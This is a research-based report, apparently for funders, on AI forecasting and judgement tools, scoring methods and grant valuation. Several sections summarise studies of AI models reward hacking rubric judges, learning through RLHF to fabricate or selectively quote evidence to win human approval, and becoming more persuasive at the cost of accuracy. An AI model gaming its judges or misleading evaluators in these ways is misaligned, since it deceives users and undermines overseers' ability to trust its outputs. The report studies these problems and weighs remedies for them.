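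The other main comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and it projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written before the final result by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The entrants aren't a fixed panel of the best human forecasters, so an AI win doesn't show that AI is better than the professionals.

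The best AI systems are probably about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised ones, which is a further reason not to fund another general forecaster.

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs a conditional forecast for each choice, but only the forecast for the choice it makes can be scored. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. A funder would still have to assume that skill in the game carries over to real treaties.

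### How many questions a comparison needs

A funder will often have to decide whether a small difference between two forecasters is real. If both answer the same questions, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the true difference in average Brier score, s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual questions, and 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence level. With d = 0.01 and s = 0.15, n is about 860. With that many questions, the test has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions.

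| True difference in Brier score | Questions for a 50% chance of detecting it | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 220 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 860 | 1,770 |
| 0.005 | 3,460 | 7,060 |
| 0.002 | 21,600 | 44,100 |

Published claims don't always meet this standard. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained model beat every leading model tested. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better. If s was 0.15, chance alone could produce a difference nine times as large.

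Turtel and colleagues' test was much bigger, but its 1,265 questions were only just enough to detect a lead of about 0.01. A lead of 0.011 over o1 was statistically significant, and another model's lead of 0.010 was not. Their value of s must have been somewhat above 0.15.

The formula also assumes the questions are independent. A forecaster who correctly guesses who will win an election may therefore get dozens of questions about the next government's policies right. If questions come in groups of ten and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (9 × 0.3) = 3.7, from 860 to about 3,200. Paleka and colleagues point out that correlated questions also reward gambling. A system that treats one election result as certain has a better chance of topping a leaderboard than one that gives honest probabilities, so they recommend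 testing over several separate periods.

Early results can easily mislead. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By April, three had fallen behind as more questions resolved, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

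A grantee with 100 resolved questions can detect only differences of about 0.03 or more. The funder and grantee should therefore agree on the number of questions before the project starts. For long-range forecasts or warning signs of catastrophe, there may not be 860 independent questions to ask.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Some forecasting mistakes can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that governments will sign a treaty on AI by 2040, and a 60% chance that they will do so by 2050. These can't both be right, because any treaty signed by 2040 is also signed by 2050. Someone who could bet at those odds would sell a $1 contract on 2040 for 70 cents, buy one on 2050 for 60 cents, and make at least 10 cents whatever happened.

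*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. Its checks cover several laws of probability, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. It also describes a program that adjusts a forecaster's answers to remove the inconsistencies. In the treaty example, the program might move both answers to about 65%.

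These checks are quick and cheap to run, and they work on questions about any date, including 2050. Training on short-range outcomes also seems to help models do better on them. On questions about events up to 2028, Chandak and colleagues' model became 44% more consistent by the betting measure and 19% more consistent by another.

But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A forecaster who gives the treaty a 10% chance by 2040 and 12% by 2050 passes the check, and so does one who gives it 90% and 92%. Both pairs of forecasts obey the laws of probability, which don't determine how likely governments are to sign treaties. Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that consistent models tend to be more accurate. That relationship could well weaken if developers trained directly on consistency, since a model could make one bad guess and derive all its other answers from it. Failing a check is therefore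 good evidence against a long-range forecaster, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour.

### From next week to 2050

In the same Forethought essay, Finnveden proposes using the plentiful short-range data to improve long-range forecasts. The method treats three ranges differently.

AI systems can write, answer and resolve huge numbers of questions about the near future, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will say. A model can learn directly from these questions, and what it learns can include rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

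There is less data for medium-range forecasts, which look one to twelve months ahead. Researchers would instruct different systems to reason in different ways, check that they did, and see which kinds of reasoning produced the best forecasts. They would then teach models to reason in those ways.

For forecasts more than about a year out, Finnveden expects no outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge the forecasts using what they had learned at medium range. He therefore wants those lessons in a form that people can understand. Someone can carefully apply a lesson like "arguments from analogy tend to work badly" to forecasts about 2050, but not a very long prompt that improves scores for unknown reasons. He would also have a team try to make AI advice subtly misleading at medium range, to see whether people noticed.

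The trained forecasters are evidence that the first stage already works, but there is less evidence about the second. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event helped most when the outcome was furthest away, but their furthest group included everything more than 14 days ahead. Training can also favour short horizons by accident. If a model is trained on events in date order, its training data always runs up to just before the next question, so it is never trained to forecast far ahead.

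The weakest inference is from medium to long range, because reasoning that works over months can fail over decades. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 0.2%. On monthly questions, the mistake adds only 0.00006 to the average Brier score, a difference that hardly any test could detect. Over 25 years, the event has about a 95% chance of happening at least once, but the forecaster would say 45%.

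Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and suggests that the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly may work badly in this field. Some experts reply that progress in different areas of AI is correlated, so these underestimates might amount to one large miss instead of many. Either way, a funder shouldn't assume that a system with an excellent record on monthly questions can be trusted to forecast the long-term effects of AI.

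Past-casting could test this inference. A research team could take a model trained only on text from before 2011, have it make predictions using several reasoning methods, and check whether the methods that worked best for 2011 also worked best for 2025. If they did, Finnveden's scheme would look much more promising. The evidence would still be limited, because a pandemic or a financial crisis affects thousands of answers at once, and there is only one history since 2010 to test against.

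## How to get a training signal from human and AI judgement

When no outcome will settle a question, as with treaty strategy, a human or an AI has to judge the answers and score them. A model trained on those scores learns to give answers the judge approves of. Whether it also learns to give correct answers depends on how well the judge can tell which answers are correct.

AI companies already train models on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns from their ratings, and the reward model then scores answers during training. An overall rating doesn't show why the rater liked an answer, so in newer methods the judge assesses something more specific.

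### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A rubric for the reading programme might give credit for reporting both trials, for mentioning that the large one was badly run, and for stating a range of likely gains. A language model acting as judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn those decisions into a reward:

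reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

The rubric weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A rubric with two essential criteria, one important one and one pitfall therefore has a total weight of 3.6. An answer that misses one essential criterion and meets the rest scores 2.6 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.72.

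Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 questions in medicine and a similar number in science. For each question, a larger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark out of ten instead of using the formula. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on marks given without a rubric.

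A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer, using 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
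| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12. Nobody has a reference answer for a treaty strategy, so the 32.0% row is the closest guide to what a strategic adviser might gain. Even that may be optimistic, because the model that wrote the criteria already had a good deal of medical knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a generic list of criteria worked worse, so somebody has to write new criteria for each question.

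For the tool that weighs conflicting studies, a developer could use automatic citation checks to score how it reports the studies and a rubric to score how it weighs them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment that similarly used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either kind of reward alone.

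### What a rubric leaves out

A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then regraded the answers. Whenever the training judge gave credit for a criterion the model had previously missed, the researchers checked whether all three regraders rejected that credit.

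With the cheap judge, the regraders rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine near the start of training and 65% by the end. With the better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The cheap judge often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that covered the right topic without making the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme case, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high mark to empty assurances that lack the required content.

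A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. The three leading models compared the medical model trained with the better judge to the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

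The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

The judges who worked without a rubric were also AI models, so their preferences don't prove that the trained model was worse. But the result casts some doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' gains, because HealthBench's own rubrics also give about three-quarters of their weight to things an answer should contain, and Gunjal's team used the same judge as the cheap one in Mahmoud's experiment.

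This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging many judgements removes the noise but not any bias the judges share. Suppose the strategic adviser can either improve its analysis, which raises true quality by 1 point, or delete its caveats, which lowers true quality by 1 point but adds 3 points of shared bias to its score. Training favours deleting the caveats, because that raises the score by 2 points and better analysis raises it by only 1.

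Early in training, a model can often raise its score by correcting real faults. As those run out, more of the gains come from exploiting bias in the scoring. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that, in earlier work on reward models, true quality rose and then fell as training continued. A steadily rising reward therefore doesn't show that an applicant's tool is still improving. The funder should ask for results from several points in training, scored by a judge that wasn't used in the training.

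Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped rising at roughly the point where real improvement stopped, so a developer could use it as a signal to end training, without paying for better judges.

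None of these remedies guarantees that someone will think of a missing criterion. Companies also have good reason to develop general methods like these. Gunjal's and Mahmoud's teams both work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. A grant would probably add more by paying specialists to write criteria for a neglected subject, especially criteria that penalise common ways of misreading conflicting trials.

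### Expert ratings of arguments

Experts may not agree on what belongs in a rubric for conceptual questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. For example, philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being, can still agree that a particular objection to it misses the point.

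The dataset contains 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target, whether its claims are correct and how clear it is. They also gave each critique an overall score.

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9, but three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique, which scored at least 0.95, is that the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her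 beliefs are true.

Experts can agree on an overall score while differing on the details. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting between 0.27 and 0.35 overall, but their scores for the critique's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94.

Cooper and colleagues tested models as judges by having them rank critiques of the same position. A wrong ranking counted as a larger error when the human scores were further apart. Random ranking had an average error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080, a little under half that. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models are probably better judges, without any help from a foundation.

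But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Across ten pairs of models with and without this "thinking", scores were higher with it in six, lower in three and the same in one. No two scores in a pair differed by more than 0.015, and the margin of error on each score was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, commercial training will improve strategic advice less than the progress in mathematics suggests.

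The dataset has weaknesses as a training signal. One researcher, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the ranking of models uses only hers, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her. Style also predicts quality, because critiques written by models are usually weak and the long ones written by the team are nearly always strong. A model trained on the ratings could therefore learn to recognise style instead of judging quality. For now the dataset is safer to use as a test, as other researchers already do. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares a model's ratings of the critiques before and after the model is trained for a different purpose.

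### How approval comes to reward persuasion

Human judges have biases too, and a model can learn to exploit them. In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

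Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one of the story experiments, people accepted 65.1% of the model's wrong answers after it was trained, up from 41.0% before. The models learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and to write programs that were harder to read.

But the experiment had serious faults, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information to answer, and the reward model didn't receive the story at all. They reran one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward by being less truthful. They didn't repeat the part with human judges.

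Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, where the judge can usually see the relevant material. But their faulty set-up resembles the position of an official judging treaty advice, who can't see the "full story" either because it hasn't happened yet. Even for that set-up, the evidence is mixed. When Chandna and colleagues put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model learned little but didn't get worse.

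Other studies point to the same danger. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. Where training or prompting increased persuasiveness, it also reduced factual accuracy. Training a strategic adviser on user ratings could unintentionally have much the same effect if users give high ratings when they feel convinced.

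AI is now better at persuasion than most people who might judge its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

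The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up.

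Rubric training could unintentionally make an adviser more persuasive, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that it produced longer answers with more claims. A developer could cheaply limit the length of answers and give judges more time. This would probably help, but it wouldn't be enough alone, because even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a champion debater.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about a single conversation but less reassuring about training, because a judge's score becomes a reward before the judge can reconsider it.

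### Decomposition, debate and self-play

Judges may do better if they have help examining an answer. Kim distinguishes an answer key, which gives the judge information they couldn't otherwise get, from a critique, which contains only what the judge could in principle work out from the question and answer, but saves them effort. For treaty advice, only the second kind of help is available.

Decomposition means splitting an argument into steps that a person can check separately. If the case for a treaty strategy has 20 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer with time to check five at random will find the mistake only a quarter of the time. Rubrics are also a form of decomposition, and Mahmoud's results show that an answer can improve on most parts while getting worse as a whole.

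In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of a judge. If one finds a faulty step in the other's argument, it has a reason to point it out, so the judge may need to check only that step. Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment whose title gives its main result, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges hadn't read the whole story they were asked about, although Chandna and colleagues point out that these judges had other help that Wen's reward model lacked.

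Debate can fail if one side makes an argument so long or tangled that nobody can find the flaw. Cooper and colleagues think such "obfuscated arguments" are at least as relevant a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they included a clarity score. Hackenburg's results suggest also giving both sides the same word limit, so that neither can win by making more claims.

In self-play, a model practises against copies of itself, as programs for the board game Go have done. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a judge decides who wins a debate, so two copies of a model could get steadily better at pleasing the judge without becoming more truthful. Forethought still recommends looking for self-play methods that there is good reason to think would lead to the truth. It argues that the right method might improve models a great deal before they are able to invent it themselves.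 The proposal has no worked example, so a funder should start with a small grant and ask the grantee to test the method on questions with known answers.

### Borrowed ground truth

A team can study judging methods on questions with known answers and then use the best method where no answer is available. In effect, the hard questions borrow ground truth from easier ones. The experiment has four steps:

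1. Choose questions. The researchers know the answers but hide them from the judges.
2. Assign methods. Judges receive different kinds of help at random, such as a single AI report, a checklist or a debate. Some receive advice from an AI instructed to mislead them.
3. Score. The researchers count how often each method leads judges to the right answer.
4. Apply. The team uses the most successful method on questions without a known answer.

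For the tool that weighs conflicting studies, the researchers could collect old disputes that a later, better trial settled. The judges would see only the earlier studies. The researchers would need about 350 independent judgements for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. At ten minutes per judgement, that is nearly 60 hours per method, which most foundations could afford to fund.

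The last step depends on the assumption that a method that works where the answer is known will also work where it isn't. There are good reasons to doubt this. A judge can check a claim about a story by finding the right passage, but no passage can settle a claim about how governments will react to a treaty. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suspects that results may differ between technical questions, such as whether a program contains a hidden flaw, and politically charged ones, such as the effects of a deal between the United States and China. Cooper and colleagues' finding about "thinking" may be a counterexample to the assumption, because long reasoning is very useful in mathematics and code but hardly improved models' ratings of conceptual arguments.

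A research team can partly test the assumption by choosing a method using one type of question, then trying it on other types that are closer to the real target. The percentages of right answers below are invented.

| Method | Questions about a story | Disputes that a later trial settled | Policy forecasts for the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI report | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Checklist | 68% | 68% | 66% |
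| Debate | 80% | 66% | 55% |

A team that tested only stories would choose debate, which is the worst method for policy forecasts. The checklist gains less on stories but keeps much more of its advantage over a single report when the questions are policy forecasts, so it would be the safer choice for treaty advice. Nobody can test whether a method's advantage carries over from policy forecasts to questions that never get an answer. If the advantage stayed the same as the questions became less like stories and more like strategy, there would be more reason to expect it to carry over.

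The test should also include a model trained to win the judges' approval. A method that works well with ordinary models might fail once a developer optimises against it, an instance of Goodhart's law. Finnveden supports Tom Davidson's related proposal to train AI systems to manipulate people under controlled conditions, see which techniques they use, and teach people to recognise those techniques.

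### When models judge other models

Human judgement is slow, so developers increasingly rely on AI judges. A developer could make a tool very good at satisfying a flawed judge and have no independent way to notice the flaw, which is one way epistemic misalignment could arise. If that tool then helps train the next judge, its mistakes may spread. Forethought calls this a regress problem and asks how to ensure that subtle errors shrink instead of compounding.

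A simple model shows what the answer depends on:

next judge's error rate = a × current judge's error rate + b

Here a is the share of the current judge's errors that carries over to the next judge, and b is the rate of new errors. Suppose the current judge is wrong 10% of the time and b is 2%. If a is 0.5, the error rate falls to 7%, then 5.5%, and eventually settles at 4%. If a is 1.2, so that each judge amplifies its predecessor's errors, the rate rises to 14%, then about 19%, then about 25%. A developer can't estimate a without some questions whose answers are known, so the borrowed-ground-truth experiments would be useful here too.

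Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their cheap judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as their better one, but that both made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. A panel of such judges could therefore all agree on a wrong verdict.

Emery Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she and the strongest AI judges disagreed most. This catches slips efficiently, but it can't catch errors that she and the models share. A developer should therefore have people recheck a random sample of ratings as well as the disagreements.

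Forethought doesn't claim to have a solution, but it recommends theoretical work on what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated when there is no clear ground truth, and practical work on how current tools fail. Both have few obvious buyers, which makes them more promising for a foundation to fund than another general-purpose AI judge.

### Judgements worth collecting now

Forethought favours collecting human judgements early because AI may not speed this work up much. Finnveden adds that past-casting, which means forecasting past events without knowing how they turned out, can work for AI models but not for people, who can't forget what they have lived through. A study of whether AI advice improves people's forecasts for the next twelve months will therefore take at least twelve months, however capable AI becomes.

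The cost of expert ratings depends on how the developer uses them. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique. At ten minutes each, their 1,458 ratings would have taken roughly 240 hours and cost $24,000 at an invented rate of $100 an hour. At the same pace, rating 52,183 items, the number of forecasting questions Chandak's team generated, would take one expert about 8,700 hours, or five years of full-time work. Expert ratings are therefore affordable for testing tools and checking AI judges, but expensive as a direct source of rewards.

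A rating of how well a 2026 model wrote a report may be of little use once models make different mistakes. Experts' assessments of particular arguments, and recordings of how they reached difficult decisions, should stay useful for longer. The grantee should keep part of the collection private, so that developers can't train on the answers before somebody uses them as a test.

The experts should also include people who disagree with one another, and the grantee should follow Cooper and colleagues in keeping each expert's original rating even if a discussion later changes that expert's mind. If half the experts rate an argument 0.9 and the other half rate it 0.1, a model trained on the average will learn to rate it 0.5, a rating no expert gave.

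## How to compare two proposals and divide a budget

A foundation choosing between a forecaster and a judgement tool, such as a strategic adviser, can put both on one scale with a simple value model:

value of a grant = (p × m × v) − (h × d × c)

- p: the chance that the project succeeds
- m: how many months earlier a working tool arrives because of the grant
- v: the value of using a working tool for a month
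- h: the chance that the project produces a misleading tool and nobody notices
- d: how many months people use the misleading tool
- c: the harm it does in a month

The first bracket is the expected benefit and the second is the expected harm. Suppose each grant costs $1 million and ten government departments would use either tool. If one unit of value is what a department gains from using a good tool for a month, v is 10. These numbers are illustrative, and a funder would have to replace them with its own estimates.

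| | Forecaster | Judgement tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 60% | 10% |
| Months gained (m) | 2 | 18 |
| Value per month (v) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected benefit | 12 | 18 |
| Chance of an undetected misleading tool (h) | about 0 | 5% |
| Expected harm, at 10 units a month for 18 months | about 0 | 9 |
| Value of the grant | 12 | 9 |

The forecaster is six times as likely to succeed as the judgement tool, but success would produce a working tool only two months sooner, because companies are building similar ones. The judgement tool is therefore the better grant, before accounting for possible harm.

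The forecaster has almost no expected harm because bad forecasts would soon show up in its scores. A 5% chance of epistemic misalignment halves the judgement tool's expected value and puts it behind the forecaster. The two grants would be equally valuable if that chance, h, were about 3.3%, since 18 − (0.033 × 18 × 10) is about 12.

Nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance of undetected harm from a 5% chance, so the model can't settle this choice. But it does show that the funder should spend its time on the risk of harm rather than on whether the forecaster's chance of success is 60% or 65%. The harm could also last much longer than 18 months, because nobody would have noticed it. If it lasted 36 months, a 5% chance of harm would cancel the judgement tool's entire benefit.

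Science funders have tried a similar method. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, describe a pilot in which reviewers of life-science proposals forecast the chance and value of each possible outcome. The method also covers a grant's counterfactual impact, or "but for" effect. In the pilot, Wu and Dworkin assumed that nobody else would achieve the outcomes, because the proposals were for work that neither universities nor companies had much reason to do.

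That shortcut would greatly overstate the value of funding the forecaster. A funder who assumed that no equivalent would appear for three years would credit the grant with 0.6 × 36 × 10 = 216 units, 18 times the figure in the table.

Wu and Dworkin also divide the chance of success into the chance that the outcome is possible and the chance that this team's method will achieve it if so. The judgement tool's 10% might be a 50% chance that anyone could build such a tool now, multiplied by a 20% chance that this team would then manage it. The distinction matters to a foundation that plans to fund several such projects. If ten projects each had a separate 10% chance, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. If they all depend on the same 50% chance that the task is possible, and each team then has a separate 20% chance, the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%.

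In Wu and Dworkin's method, reviewers estimate value by scoring each outcome from 1 to 10 for science and again for society, and each extra point means twice the impact. Suppose a judgement tool scores 4 for science and 8 for society. A plain average would be 6, but their formula gives about 7.1, which means more than twice as much impact. This keeps a low score for one from hiding an exceptional score for the other. The scores are still opinions, and the pilot relied on a panel of experts to judge the actual impact afterwards. If the project were a strategic adviser, the panel would have the usual difficulties judging its advice.

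### The value of being able to stop

In the model so far, a foundation spends the whole $1 million whatever happens. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) points out that research funders can review a project as information comes in, and should take this into account when they first decide whether to fund it. A project may be worth starting mainly because the funder can stop it cheaply.

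Suppose the forecaster's team can run a test after spending $0.2 million, and that the test reveals every project that is going to fail. The foundation pays in stages and stops the failures there. The expected cost is then

(0.6 × $1 million) + (0.4 × $0.2 million) = $0.68 million

The expected benefit is still 12 units, so the return rises from 12 to 17.6 units per million dollars. That is almost level with the judgement tool's 18 before harm, and nearly twice its 9 after harm. (The comparison assumes that the foundation can spend the money it saves on something equally good.)

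Early stopping is worth even more on a project that will probably fail. If the judgement tool had an equally good test that also caught the misleading versions, its expected cost would fall to $0.28 million and its return would rise to about 64 units per million dollars. But nobody has such a test, and the tool is hard to stop early for the same reason it is hard to check.

An early test that can't tell good projects from bad can be worse than no test. Suppose reviewers of the judgement tool stop half of all projects after $0.2 million, but choose no better than chance. This halves the expected benefit to 9 units but cuts the expected cost only to $0.6 million, so the return before harm falls from 18 to 15. A funder should therefore ask what the early review can detect before counting it as an advantage. Errors in a forecaster's test do less damage. If the test wrongly stopped one good forecaster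 in five, the return would fall from 17.6 to about 16.4.

A funder can also learn from failures, and Wu and Dworkin suggest that reviewers could assign failures their own value. Take the 50% chance that a judgement tool is possible and the 20% chance that any one team succeeds if it is. After three clear failures, the chance that the tool is possible drops to about 34%, and the next team's chance of success drops from 10% to about 7%. The foundation can then move its money elsewhere. But it learns nothing from a failure if the tool's users still say they are very happy with it.

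Slow results add to the risk of investing in research, as Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) explain. They give the example of the astronomer Michel Mayor, who began developing an instrument in 1990 and used it with his student Didier Queloz to discover a planet around another star in 1995. Several other teams had been searching since the 1970s without success. Anyone reviewing the project in 1993 would have seen no discovery yet and would have known that another team might make one first. A funder of long-range forecasting or treaty advice is in a similar position, except that it may never see a clear result.

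### Timing and diminishing returns

A tool is worth more in some months than in others. Suppose treaty negotiations last two months, during which a good tool is worth 60 units a month instead of 10. If the forecaster's two-month lead falls exactly then, its expected benefit is 0.6 × 2 × 60 = 72. The judgement tool's 18-month lead would include the negotiations and 16 ordinary months, giving an expected benefit of 28. Its expected harm would be 14, since a misleading tool would also do more damage during negotiations. That leaves a net benefit of 14, far below the forecaster's 72. But if a company's forecaster will be ready before the negotiations anyway, the expected benefit of funding the forecaster falls back to 12, and the judgement tool is slightly better.

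Because timing matters so much, every applicant has a reason to claim that its tool will be ready when it is most needed. The funder should lower its estimate of each tool's chance of success to allow for delay. A tool meant to help with a treaty, for example, gets none of the extra value of good timing if it arrives a month after the signing.

Bringing AI applications forward may also do harm. In its 2025 appendices on AI tools, Forethought notes that some tools could speed up AI progress in general, leaving society less time to prepare for its dangers. It thinks the effect is very small for tools such as automated negotiators but possibly significant for tools that automate research, and recommends counting it as a harm. Coefficient Giving considered the same risk before its call for proposals on forecasting and reasoning, and judged that the benefits were probably larger, partly because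 the grants were modest. In the value model, this harm would be another amount to subtract, probably a larger one for the coding-heavy research assistant than for a treaty adviser.

Returns also fall as a foundation spends more in one area, because the best team gets the first grant and later teams are weaker or repeat some of its work. Suppose each further $1 million in an area returns 20% less than the million before. With early stopping, the first million spent on forecasters returns 17.6 units, the second 14.1, the third 11.3 and the fourth 9.0. The fourth returns about as much as the first million spent on judgement tools, so a foundation that ranks forecasters first still has reason to fund judgement tools as well.

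But returns can rise before they fall. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the forum writer saulius says he used to see it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on problems such as the treatment of baitfish. He later decided it was also a disadvantage, because whoever starts work on a new cause has to pay set-up costs and can't learn from predecessors.

The first million granted for a strategic adviser might all go on finding suitable experts and working out what good advice looks like. If it produced no tool and the next two million returned 9 units per million, the average across all three would be 6. A foundation that made only one small grant would get nothing. It should either commit enough to get past the set-up stage or leave the area alone, unless another funder has agreed to continue the work.

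### Checkable targets first

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden describes the advantages of starting with tools that are easy to score. Developers quickly learn what works. A good demonstration can persuade AI companies and governments to prepare for much stronger epistemic tools, even if its method is useless with later models or a richer company eventually overtakes the team that built it. An early start also gives the AI system and its makers a longer track record, which helps people decide later whether to trust them.

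Finnveden is only moderately enthusiastic about demonstrations, because he doesn't know whether one more would change anybody's mind. People may form their expectations of AI mainly from how clever the models seem and how quickly they are changing the world.

Coefficient Giving also leaned towards projects that are easier to check. In its call for proposals, it was more confident about its plans for forecasting than for other kinds of sound reasoning, and expected to fund more forecasting projects, though it said this could change. In February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, it announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. It gave no reason in the announcement, so the decision isn't good evidence that forecasting grants had failed.

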